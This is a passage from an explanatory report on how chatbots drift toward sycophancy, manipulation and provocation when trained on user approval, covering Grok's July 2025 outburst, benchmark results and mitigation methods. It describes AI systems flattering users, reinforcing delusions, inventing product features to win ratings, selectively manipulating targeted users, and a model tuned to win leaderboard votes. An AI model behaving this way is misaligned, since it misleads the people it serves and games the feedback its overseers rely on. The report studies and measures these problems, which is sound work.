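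*Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 of Grok's replies and found that the median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Replies in Migliarini and colleagues' sample averaged nearly 39 likes. The samples differ, but a gap this large suggests that a few very popular replies collect most of the likes. A model trained on likes would learn mainly from those few replies and from whatever made them popular.

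### The outburst of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, some of which praised Hitler. After experiments, the Grok team at xAI, its developer, singled out three instructions. These told Grok to be engaging, not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The team said that together they led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a conversation, including hate speech. An update to code separate from the language model had brought back these old instructions for 16 hours.

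The statement does not mention training on reactions. That fits how suddenly the behaviour appeared, since a habit learned from reactions would probably have grown over several rounds of training. But xAI has not published its experiments, so outsiders cannot check which instructions mattered. The model's earlier training must also have contributed, because instructions can only draw out replies the model can already write. A model told to be engaging relies on what it has learned about what engages people, presumably in large part from human posts that drew attention by being outrageous.

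The outburst also casts doubt on the low toxicity rate of 0.09% in *@GROKSET*. The dataset covers July 2025, yet its classifier found no threats or attacks on people's identity. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them, and they sampled about half as many conversations as usual that month. They therefore treat the rate as a lower bound.

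The instruction to reflect a user's tone resembles the mirroring that the annotators saw, but the July update cannot explain all of Grok's abuse, because one of the flagged insults dates from March, almost four months earlier. In that reply, Grok called a user a "dipshit" while correcting them about a page that the US Department of Defense had taken down and restored.

### What a direct test would need

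None of these cases shows what happens when a developer trains a bot on public reactions, so the lack of adaptation on Moltbook is little reassurance about a bot whose developer does train it this way. A direct test would start with several copies of one model, all with the same instructions:

- one trained on the reactions to its own posts;
- one trained for just as long on the same reactions, shuffled among its posts;
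- one that keeps its original weights but can read its scores;
- one that keeps its original weights and never sees a score.

The shuffled version would show which changes come from further training in general, and the third would separate the effects of learning from those of simply reading the scores. Parts of this are already practical. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers gave agents on Moltbook different operating rules and told some not to keep memory between sessions.

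The readers should know that they are reading a bot, and the researchers should assign the copies to conversations at random. The researchers would also need to train separate copies on likes, comments and readers' considered ratings, because the three may reward different things. Afterwards, every copy should answer the same posts away from the network, so that one copy does not look worse merely because it attracted angrier users. People who don't know which copy wrote which reply could then judge how provocative each reply is. They would need to judge about 2,300 replies from each copy to reliably detect a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of provocative replies.

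The hardest part of the experiment is avoiding harm to readers and to anyone the bot attacks. Moderators could hold back the worst posts, but the bot would then get no reactions to them, so the experiment could underestimate how provocative the bot would have become.

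## How drift is measured and why tests miss it

A chatbot that flatters its users may have done so before anyone trained it on approval. To show drift, researchers need to compare versions of the same model from before and after the training, using the same prompts and scoring. If they also vary how much approval counts in training, they can check whether the trait grows with it. Meta's assistant, for example, said goodbye more often when the team gave more weight to heart reactions.

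### Before and after training

Most companies release only the finished model. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three small open models whose developers also published versions from earlier stages of training. They tested each model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example replies, and again after preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two replies. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses at each stage.

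| What the test counts | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer under pressure | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validating or sparing the user when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. On the advice test, OLMo 3 had already risen from 53% after pretraining to 84% after supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data probably matters more than people's preferences.

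That conclusion is weak evidence about the effect of thumbs and hearts, because users supplied few of the preferences in these experiments. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe OLMo 3's preference data in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. In nearly half the pairs, the reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, was automatically preferred to one from a tiny model. GPT-4.1 picked the preferred reply in most of the others. Some of the supervised fine-tuning examples also came from chatbots that had been through preference training, so people's taste for agreement could have entered earlier, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

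Blank and colleagues found a much larger change in OLMo 3. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, then challenged the answers with lines such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo 3 gave up 12% of its correct answers before preference training and 32% after it. On the pressure test in the table, the rise over the same step was only 3.3 points. Both teams found that sycophancy under pressure rose in OLMo 3 and fell in Tülu 3, but a developer who had run only the test in the table would have seen little reason to worry. The rise on that test was smaller possibly because its rebuttals include justifications and citations for the wrong answer, and OLMo 3 already gave in to those most of the time before preference training.

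Blank and colleagues then reversed the labels on the pairs from the two Qwen models. The trained chatbot gave in to false corrections 35% of the time when the large model's replies were preferred, and 0.6% of the time when the tiny model's were. This is strong evidence that the choice of winners caused the drift, although the team found no training example of a chatbot giving in. The large model, Qwen3-32B, gives in 22.5 times as often as the tiny one, and the new chatbot apparently picked up this tendency from ordinary-looking replies. A company that sees sycophancy rise after training on user votes should therefore check which models wrote the winning replies as well as what the voters liked.

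In an older experiment, reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tracked Claude 2 through reinforcement learning with a reward model trained partly on human votes. As training went on, its feedback depended more on whether users liked the work, and it repeated more of their mistakes, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. But when the team used the same reward model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 drafts from an earlier Claude model, more drafts meant fewer repeated mistakes. A reward model's effect depends on which replies a chatbot already writes, so the same reward model can push two chatbots in opposite directions.

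A model's behaviour can also change while its average score stays the same. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed 30 training paths, from 10 model families, through 741 saved versions. It found that the questions a model gives in on are mostly settled during the training after pretraining. Two versions could have the same score but give in on quite different subjects.

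Comparing a chatbot with people shows whether its behaviour is unusual, but not when that behaviour arose. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares chatbots' personal advice with people's answers to the same questions. In its later results, 11 models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). Some of that gap may not be sycophancy, since models and people often differ in their moral judgments for other reasons (*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, 2026). The result also depends on which people are used for comparison, since a forum known for blunt replies will make almost any chatbot look soft.

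### What the main tests score

Tests of factual agreement usually have the user dispute the chatbot's answer. SycEval, a widely used example, separates cases where the model abandons a correct answer from cases where it corrects a wrong one. But some answers would have changed even if the user had not objected. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) account for this by replaying each conversation without the user's objection and subtracting the changes that still occur.

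One study tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 moral dilemmas and found that the wording of the user's objection largely determines which models look sycophantic. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without an objection. When the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another, the increase was under 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points with the opposite opinion and 22 with the mild dispute. Across ten of the models, rankings based on the two kinds of objection had a correlation of about zero.

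*ELEPHANT* looks for four things in replies to people who ask for advice:

- emotional validation;
- indirect guidance or softened criticism;
- acceptance of the user's assumptions;
- siding with whichever party to a dispute is asking.

The last of these needs the least interpretation. Researchers describe a conflict to the chatbot from one person's side and then, in a fresh conversation, from the other's. If the chatbot tells both people they did nothing wrong, it has probably judged by who was asking. The 11 models did this in 48% of cases. Ordinary kindness can count as a fault on the other three. A reply that acknowledged how much the stolen slides hurt, and then suggested talking to the colleague, would probably score as validation.

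Tests of whether chatbots reinforce delusions need longer conversations. In Spiral-Bench, a language model plays the user for 20 turns while another model scores the chatbot on nine behaviours, including praise, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions. *DelusionEval* (2026) reports that every model in the original Spiral-Bench study reinforced delusions. It also criticises Spiral-Bench and similar tests for not using real conversations between users and chatbots.

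Two tests from 2025 cover companion-style behaviour and manipulative design. INTIMA, by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face, uses 368 prompts like those people write to AI companions and records whether each reply encourages the attachment, sets a boundary or does neither. DarkBench, by Kran and colleagues, uses 660 prompts to test for six manipulative patterns, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and posing as a friend to keep the user coming back. Both tests use single messages, so they could easily miss a plea to stay that appears only when a user tries to end a longer chat.

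These tests barely cover provocation. The closest is *FIGS*, whose rules forbid blame that goes beyond the evidence. In its running example, a colleague has missed a deadline, and a chatbot fails if it calls the colleague malicious or drafts a demand for their dismissal. The inflaming reply about the slides would fail for the same reason. But *FIGS* counts this as sycophancy, so its headline score doesn't distinguish a chatbot that stirs up anger from one that overpraises a poem. It also tests only private conversations. Researchers' checks of public posts look for insults, swearing or populist phrases, so they would pass a polite post that enraged half its readers. A developer could run all of these tests without learning whether a chatbot had become more provocative.

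### Results for recent models

*FIGS*, published in September 2026, has some of the newest scores. A simulated user sends each chatbot five messages, pressing harder or changing its approach depending on the replies. A judge model then scores the conversation separately for sycophancy and for coldness, which means ignoring or distorting what the user shared or overriding their choices. The table gives failure rates for four of the eight models.

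| Model | Sycophantic | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | 26.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 5.5% |

Repeating the test moved sycophancy scores by 3 to 5 points, so Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra are effectively tied. A test of sycophancy alone would miss that Grok was cold far more often. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, which suggests that single-message tests miss most of the problem. The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so the rates do not show how often these models flatter people in daily use. The team wrote two versions of each scenario and, if only one made a DeepSeek model fail, kept that one.

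How researchers access the model also matters. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which mainly used the programming interface meant for developers. Ordinary users access the same model through an app, where the company may add instructions, memory or filters. Klem and Peters asked four chatbots the *ELEPHANT* questions through both the programming interface and the app.

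| Chatbot | Sycophantic in the app | Sycophantic through the developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four chatbots were more sycophantic in their apps than through the developer interface. DeepSeek was the exception, mainly because its app sided with both parties to a dispute in 43% of cases, compared with 82% through the developer interface. Klem and Peters could not tell which feature of the apps made the difference. They cite an audit of GPT-4o by Kirgis and colleagues that found more overt praise through the developer interface than in ChatGPT. A company therefore can't apply a simple correction to developer-interface results, and has to test the product itself to find out whether it has drifted.

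### Who decides what counts as sycophantic?

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, describe five ways researchers test chatbots for sycophancy: giving the chatbot a user's biography, asking it "Are you sure?", planting misleading words in a question, pairing an image with a false description, and having a second language model judge the replies. They object that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceived the supposedly sycophantic replies. Without such evidence, they argue, researchers should use a narrower term such as "agreeableness bias".

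The objection has little force when a chatbot abandons a correct sum because the user complained, since the new answer is wrong whether or not it is called sycophancy. It matters much more for tone. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that 94% considered sycophancy a significant problem. The experts mostly agreed that flattery and one-sided framing count as sycophancy, but were divided over softening feedback and avoiding criticism. Test rankings also conflict, with SycEval ranking Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested and *ELEPHANT* ranking it as the least.

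Some newer tests compare their automated judges with people. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its judge matched the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 replies. But the labellers were three of the paper's authors, so this shows that the judge applies the team's definition, not that users share it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* addresses this gap more directly, with a questionnaire that its developers validated for both human and automated raters. Excitement, one of the qualities it measures, was associated with a favourable view of the chatbot, while obsequiousness was not. People can evidently notice some of what researchers call sycophancy and like it.

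Asking users is not enough either. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people described the agreeing chatbot as objective about as often as the critical one, so their opinions would not have revealed the difference. For measuring drift, a fixed definition is more important than a perfect one, provided its errors affect the chatbot equally before and after training. They will not if the judge mistakes warmth for agreement and training has made the chatbot warmer. People, including some users, should therefore check the judge on replies from before and after training.

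### How a random sample hides targeted harm

In Williams and colleagues' experiments, standard benchmarks missed a chatbot that had learned to manipulate a small group of users. An auditor reading real conversations can miss one too. If 2% of users trigger a harmful behaviour in 80% of their chats, nobody else triggers it, and everyone chats equally often, it appears in 1.6% of all chats (0.02 × 0.8). An auditor who reads 200 chats at random will find about three cases on average, with about a 4% chance (0.984²⁰⁰) of finding none. In 200 chats from those 2% of users, the auditor would find about 160.

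Three cases may not cause alarm, particularly if the judge makes mistakes. If it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless chats, it would flag about two chats in 200 before the drift and about five after it. An unchanged chatbot would produce five or more flags about one time in twenty, so the auditor could easily attribute the rise to chance. In 200 chats from the vulnerable group alone, the count would rise from two to about 160.

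Auditors have difficulty knowing which users to sample. Williams and colleagues' chatbot could pick out its targets by their favourite colour, which no auditor would think to check. Auditors can instead send the same request with many different user histories and look for histories that change the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did something similar with 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Most test questions include no user history, so they would miss this increase as well.

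### What leaderboard votes reward

Developers also compare models on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, visitors read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, examined 12,759 of these votes. The more agreeable reply won 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap grew to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. For the same kind of claim, the less agreeable reply won more often, by 2.3 points, in a dataset of judgments collected from annotators in five countries to study diverse values. The preference for agreement therefore depends on who votes and what they are asked. The two replies in an Arena vote usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have won for other reasons.

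In April 2025, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for its new Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena's leaderboard, which put the model in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version, and many of its replies were long, chatty and full of emojis. When the downloadable version joined the leaderboard, it ranked around 32nd. The two versions may have differed in other ways too, but the episode showed how far a model tuned for voters could outrank the one its developer released.

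LMArena had offered a ranking adjusted for style since August 2024, and it made this the default after the Llama 4 episode. The adjustment adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + w × (style of A − style of B)

Style here means the length of the reply and its use of headings, lists and bold text. The style weights w and the models' strengths are both estimated from the votes. Suppose two models are equally strong, but one model's style adds 0.4 to its log-odds of winning. It will win 60% of their contests and, without the adjustment for style, would score about 70 points higher on the Arena's scale. The adjustment should remove that gap.

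The adjustment removes only the effects of the features it measures. LMArena later analysed emojis and emotional tone as well, but agreement with the user is harder to count than bold text. A chatbot that told every voter they were right, in short, plain sentences, would keep its advantage. The adjustment can also overcorrect, since some long answers win because they explain more.

### Outcomes after a week or a month

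Votes and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are useful for finding faults that people notice at once, such as a rude or confusing reply. But users give them too early to report what happens when they follow the advice. A company could find out by randomly assigning users to two versions of the chatbot, still collecting instant ratings, and asking some of those users a week later what they did and how it turned out.

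Later measurements can miss drift too. The flattering GPT-4o update also did well on daily return visits in OpenAI's misleading A/B test, so a company has to measure what happened to users as well as whether they came back. Asking users for their opinions later may not reveal the harm either, because people who have come to believe something false may still be satisfied, as some of Claude's users were. A follow-up would need to check whether the belief is true and, where possible, ask someone else affected, such as the colleague accused of taking the slides.

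Follow-ups are slow, and many people won't answer them. People whose quarrel went badly may be the least likely to reply. There would probably be too few answers to train a reward model, but a few thousand could show whether the version that gets more hearts also leads to more regretted messages, which hearts alone can't show.

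## Training and release changes that reduce drift

A developer who finds drift can change the reward, the data behind it, the finished chatbot or the rules for releasing it. The simplest change is to give approval less weight. In Meta's experiment with hearts, the assistant repeated its goodbyes only when hearts had the higher of the two weights. But approval also helps developers find rude or confusing replies, so researchers have looked for ways to suppress one unwanted trait and keep the rest of the signal. They have tried most of these methods only on small models or with simulated users.

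### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of every reply that agrees with a user's false claim. Corrections keep their full reward. The right size for λ follows from their formula for drift. The penalty multiplies e^(βr) by e^(−βλ) for every agreeing reply, so the average for agreeing replies falls from m₁ to m₁ × e^(−βλ), while the average for corrections, m₀, stays the same. Training leaves the share of agreement unchanged when the two averages are equal:

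m₁ × e^(−βλ) = m₀, which gives λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If m₁ is already smaller than m₀, training makes agreement rarer without help, and λ is zero.

In the earlier example, 20% of the base policy's replies agree, the reward tilt is 0.5 and β is 2. Then m₁ = e and m₀ = 1, so λ = ½ × ln(e) = 0.5. The table shows the effect of other penalties.

| Penalty | Tilt after the penalty | Agreement after training |
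|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 8% |

The penalty equals the tilt here only because all agreeing replies have the same score. In the example with a few charming, very high-scoring replies, the average tilt is against agreement, so a developer who looked only at averages would apply no penalty, but the formula gives a penalty of about 1.12 at a β of 1.

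Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the base policy, their penalty produces the one closest to what training would otherwise have produced, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty doesn't change the relative odds of any two agreeing replies, or of any two corrective replies. A chatbot should therefore keep much of what it learned about clarity and style.

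In the charming example, the penalty brings agreement down from 43% to the original 20%, but about 89% of the agreeing replies are now in the charming style, compared with 5% before training. Users would see agreement as often as they did before training, but in a style they like much more.

A separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computing, so Shapira and colleagues describe a version with a single λ that holds average agreement at its old level. Suppose half the prompts have a tilt of 0.5 and half a tilt of −0.5, with the same base rate and β as before. A penalty of about 0.15 would keep average agreement at 20%, but agreement would still drift up to 34% on the first half, where people most want it, and down to 6% on the second.

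The larger difficulty is detecting agreement, since a reply can endorse a claim by leaving out the objections to it. If the detector misses half of all agreeing replies, agreement would still rise to 32% with a penalty of 0.5, and nearly three-quarters of it would be of the kind the detector misses. The developer must also know which claims are false, or the penalty will train the chatbot to contradict people who are right. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a chatbot with their penalty and leave open whether it preserves more of the benefits of training than cruder methods do.

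### Detecting sycophancy inside the reward model

One such detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the reward model. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained one on about 400 labelled examples. Some were questions on which the user was wrong, and others were comments on poems that users said they liked or disliked. The probe classified 94% of the held-out examples correctly. To get the new reward, they subtracted a multiple of the probe's sycophancy score from the old one.

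To test it, they had a chatbot comment on 300 poems. For each poem, the user gave no opinion, claimed to like it or claimed to dislike it. GPT-4 then judged which comments were more positive. When the reward model UltraRM chose among up to 32 drafts, the chatbot's comments depended more on the user's opinion as the number of drafts increased. The probe's penalty reversed this trend.

A chatbot trained on the scores of a second reward model, Starling-RM, was only slightly more sycophantic than before. Sycophancy fell as Starling-RM chose among more drafts, even without the probe's penalty, and fell faster with it. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have lacked the bias because it was trained only on preferences generated by AI, or because it was too small to learn the bias. They admit that the first explanation is shaky because the AI that supplied the preferences was itself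 prone to sycophancy. Either way, a developer should measure how much a reward model favors sycophancy before correcting for it.

The experiment changed which drafts the chatbot sent but not its weights, and no users took part. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the comments became less useful. They gave the sycophancy score about three-quarters as much influence on the choice of draft as the original reward, so some loss of quality would be unsurprising. Probes can fail on unfamiliar text, and outsiders cannot add one to a reward model that a company keeps private.

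OpenAI used a related method to train GPT-5. According to the model's system card, published in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and made the score part of the reward. On OpenAI's own test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052. In early measurements of live conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. An outside audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, also found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT after the change of model, though levels of both were still substantial. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for the whole decline.

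### Better examples and better raters

Developers can also add training examples in which the right answer does not depend on the user's opinion. In one example, a user introduces herself as a professor of linguistics and states that "this movie rocks!" is a negative review, and the model learns to call it positive. Papadatos and Freedman report that Wei and colleagues' training of this kind reduced sycophancy by an average of 20% on survey questions about language research. It did not help on questions about politics or philosophy. Similarly, Williams and colleagues' safety data did little about harms it did not cover.

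Another option is to collect preferences from different people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's older HH-RLHF data, crowdworkers imagined they had written the requests and chose the more agreeable reply 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which had annotators in five countries, the gap was only 1.5 points. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, annotators favored the less agreeable reply by 7.7 points.

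Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and checking that a dataset does not reward agreement mostly in cases where users need correcting. They did not train a model on such data, so the benefit is untested. No single rebalancing rule is likely to suit every dataset. As the stakes of a claim rose, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF.

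When a language model grades replies in place of people, the wording of its instructions also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They picked 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy and trained a small Llama model twice for each, once with rules that favoured the value and once with rules that favoured its opposite.

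After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to favour these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values and 37.9% for those trained with neutral rules. Rewriting a bad rule takes little effort, but in this experiment it reduced inappropriate agreement by only a few percentage points. The largest difference was 6 points, for supportiveness. Empathy was the only value whose opposite did not bring agreement below the neutral average, which weakly suggests that discouraging empathy does little to make models more honest.

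### Ignoring hostile raters

Some people give feedback in order to spoil a chatbot, which was an obvious risk after Tay for any developer who wanted a chatbot to learn from the public. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a chatbot that Meta released partly to study such learning, and argues that it requires methods that can withstand adversarial users. Meta collected conversations and trained the model in large batches instead of updating it after each conversation, so it had time to remove bad data.

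The next version, BlenderBot 3x, was trained on those conversations and users' feedback on them, with techniques meant to make it learn from helpful users and ignore those trying to trick it into toxic replies. Human evaluators rated the new version above the old one, but problems remained in the conversations of both, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023).

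Filtering out hostile raters would protect a public bot against a campaign like the one that ruined Tay. It would do much less to reduce sycophancy, because people who reward flattery are mostly sincere. A filter that discounts raters who disagree with the majority could even make sycophancy worse. If most users prefer agreement, the filter would classify people who reward a needed correction as hostile.

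### Ratings after the consequences

Users rate advice before they know how it turns out, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by raising false hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive by showing raters a simulated outcome before they judged the chatbot. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer choosing among three products. The chatbot can see every product feature, but the customer has to ask about them. After the customer decides, a language model simulates what happens next, for example that the new television lacks the 8K resolution the customer needed.

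The simulation can be imperfect, as long as the chatbot's claims do not influence it. A chatbot that falsely promises 8K resolution can change what the customer expects, but it cannot change the simulated television, so the promise earns no reward.

Liang and colleagues trained Llama models on ratings from simulated customers, using 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. When customers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training but the real value of their decisions fell, and the chatbot learned to claim features that products lacked. When customers rated the advice after the outcome, satisfaction and real value both rose.

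They then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, with half using each. Their measure of real value, "true utility", is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it is the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
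| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots were almost equally popular at the end of the conversation, so an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have given no reason to prefer the honest one. This is the most encouraging result for any of the training methods because the change barely reduced immediate approval. The method is also one of the few that researchers have tested on people.

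The shop is an unusually easy case, though, because participants picked from fixed questions and read prewritten answers about clear-cut facts, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. To use the method on the message about the stolen slides, a developer would need a model that can predict how the colleague and the rest of the team would react to an accusation. If that model predicted that confrontations would end well, the inflaming reply would score highly even in hindsight. The method also had only a small effect on general sycophancy. On a separate test, where lower scores are better, the original Llama model scored 68.5%, the version trained on immediate ratings 70.0%, and the version trained on later ratings 66.7%.

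### Steering a model's internal activity

A trained chatbot often represents a trait such as sycophancy as a direction in its internal activity, which developers can find by comparing its activity during sycophantic and honest replies. Subtracting some of that direction while the chatbot writes should make it less sycophantic. Papadatos and Freedman describe an early experiment by Rimsky and colleagues on two Llama 2 models, in which subtracting the direction reduced sycophancy, but adding it sometimes did too.

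Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such directions in *Persona Vectors*. A language model takes a description of a trait and writes instructions that encourage or discourage it. The vector is the difference between the chatbot's average activity under the encouraging instructions and under the discouraging ones. They tested vectors for sycophancy, malice and making things up on two models with seven and eight billion parameters. Steering the finished models away from a trait reduced it, but strong steering also lowered their scores on general knowledge.

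Their better method was to add the sycophancy vector while training the model on data that would make it sycophantic, then remove the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the sycophancy found in the data, training built less of it into the weights. This limited the drift and did less damage to the model's general knowledge. The vectors can also flag training examples likely to cause a trait before training begins.

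Chen and colleagues did not train on user approval or test the steered models on users. Kirk and colleagues steered chatbots that real people used, but not to undo drift. A vector for provocation, or for pleading with a user who is leaving, should be possible in principle.

### Instructions, warnings and user profiles

An instruction to the model is the easiest change to make, since a developer can write or delete one in minutes. OpenAI used one as an emergency measure in April 2025, before it could restore the older model. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives two typical examples. The milder one is to avoid being overly agreeable and to point out errors gently. The firmer one includes the line "Treat the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree."

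Instructions can have large effects in simulations. In a Georgia Tech study reported in October 2026, telling a chatbot not to merely agree cut its validation of delusions by 73.8%. The accuracy instruction in *FIGS* also helped, but El and Zou's models drifted despite being given one. An instruction therefore does not cancel a reward that favors the opposite behavior.

The effect can also fade during a conversation. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) told chatbots to be honest after they had begun to endorse a simulated user's delusion. The chatbots pushed back, but returned to agreeing within a few turns once the user resumed the original story. They criticised the same claims correctly when shown them outside the conversation, so they did not lack the knowledge. Luthra suspects that a chatbot's earlier agreement leads it to agree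 again, but has not tested this, and ran most of the experiments on one model, Claude Haiku 5.5. If this explanation is right, an instruction should work better from the first message than later on, and starting a new chat may help more than arguing in the old one.

Warning users about sycophancy does not remove the need to change the chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) mathematically models users who update their beliefs perfectly rationally. These users could still become confident in a false belief when they knew the chatbot might be sycophantic. The same could happen when the chatbot stated only true facts, because it could choose those that favoured the user's theory.

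Developers can also change what a chatbot knows about its user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a profile of the user, inappropriate agreement rose by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Placing a long conversation about science and mathematics between the profile and the question reduced the profile's effect from 7 points to about 4. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for correction. Users would lose some convenience, and developers would need to recognise such tasks in advance. All the profiles were synthetic, so a real user's patchy history could have a smaller effect.

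### Rewarding approval from both sides

None of these experiments was designed to reduce provocation. The most relevant ideas come from social media ranking. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced anger in Milli and colleagues' study, but it may also favour posts that readers already agree with.

Cross-group approval can reduce drift toward provocation by rewarding content only if groups that usually disagree both like it. Suppose 80% of a bot's audience supports one party. An inflammatory reply pleases 90% of the party's supporters and 10% of its opponents, while a calmer reply pleases 60% and 50%. If the reward is overall approval, the inflammatory reply scores 74% and the calmer one 58%. If the reward is the approval of the less satisfied group, the inflammatory reply scores 10% and the calmer one 50%, so training favors the calmer reply.

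X uses this principle for Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts. It shows a note widely only if people who have disagreed in past ratings rate it helpful. This rule determines which notes people see and is not used to train Grok or any other chatbot.

The closest experiment with a language model is *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), by Bakker and colleagues. They trained a model to write statements on political questions that a group with differing opinions could accept. A reward model predicted how much each member would like a statement, and the system chose the one with the best combined prediction. More than 70% of the time, people preferred these statements to those of a model that had only been given instructions. But the model wrote for small groups rather than replying to strangers in public, and the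 team did not measure whether it made anyone less angry. No published experiment seems to have trained a social bot on cross-group approval and then measured provocation.

A bot trained on cross-group approval could well become bland. It would also avoid true statements one side dislikes, such as the result of a disputed election, and would have no reason to correct a mistake both sides share. Its training would therefore need a separate reward for accuracy.

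### Release decisions and newer models

After withdrawing its flattering update in 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgment. It also promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations, and to let some users try new models early.

Keeping these promises mostly takes time, though it occasionally means giving up a popular model. People who volunteer for early tests of new ChatGPT versions are probably keen users already. If keen users like flattery more than others do, relying on their feedback could repeat the mistake of the A/B test.

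OpenAI had also promised users a choice of personalities, and it added several when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. This could reduce the pressure to find a single manner that pleases everyone. But it could also let the users most drawn to flattery choose the most flattering personality, so the problem would come from their settings instead of from training.

Other companies have also reported progress, mostly against their own earlier models. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. It also ran a harder test, in which the new models had to continue conversations that had already gone wrong with older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic said it had trained Haiku to push back more, which could feel excessive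 to users, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. It therefore deliberately accepted less correction in Opus in exchange for more warmth.

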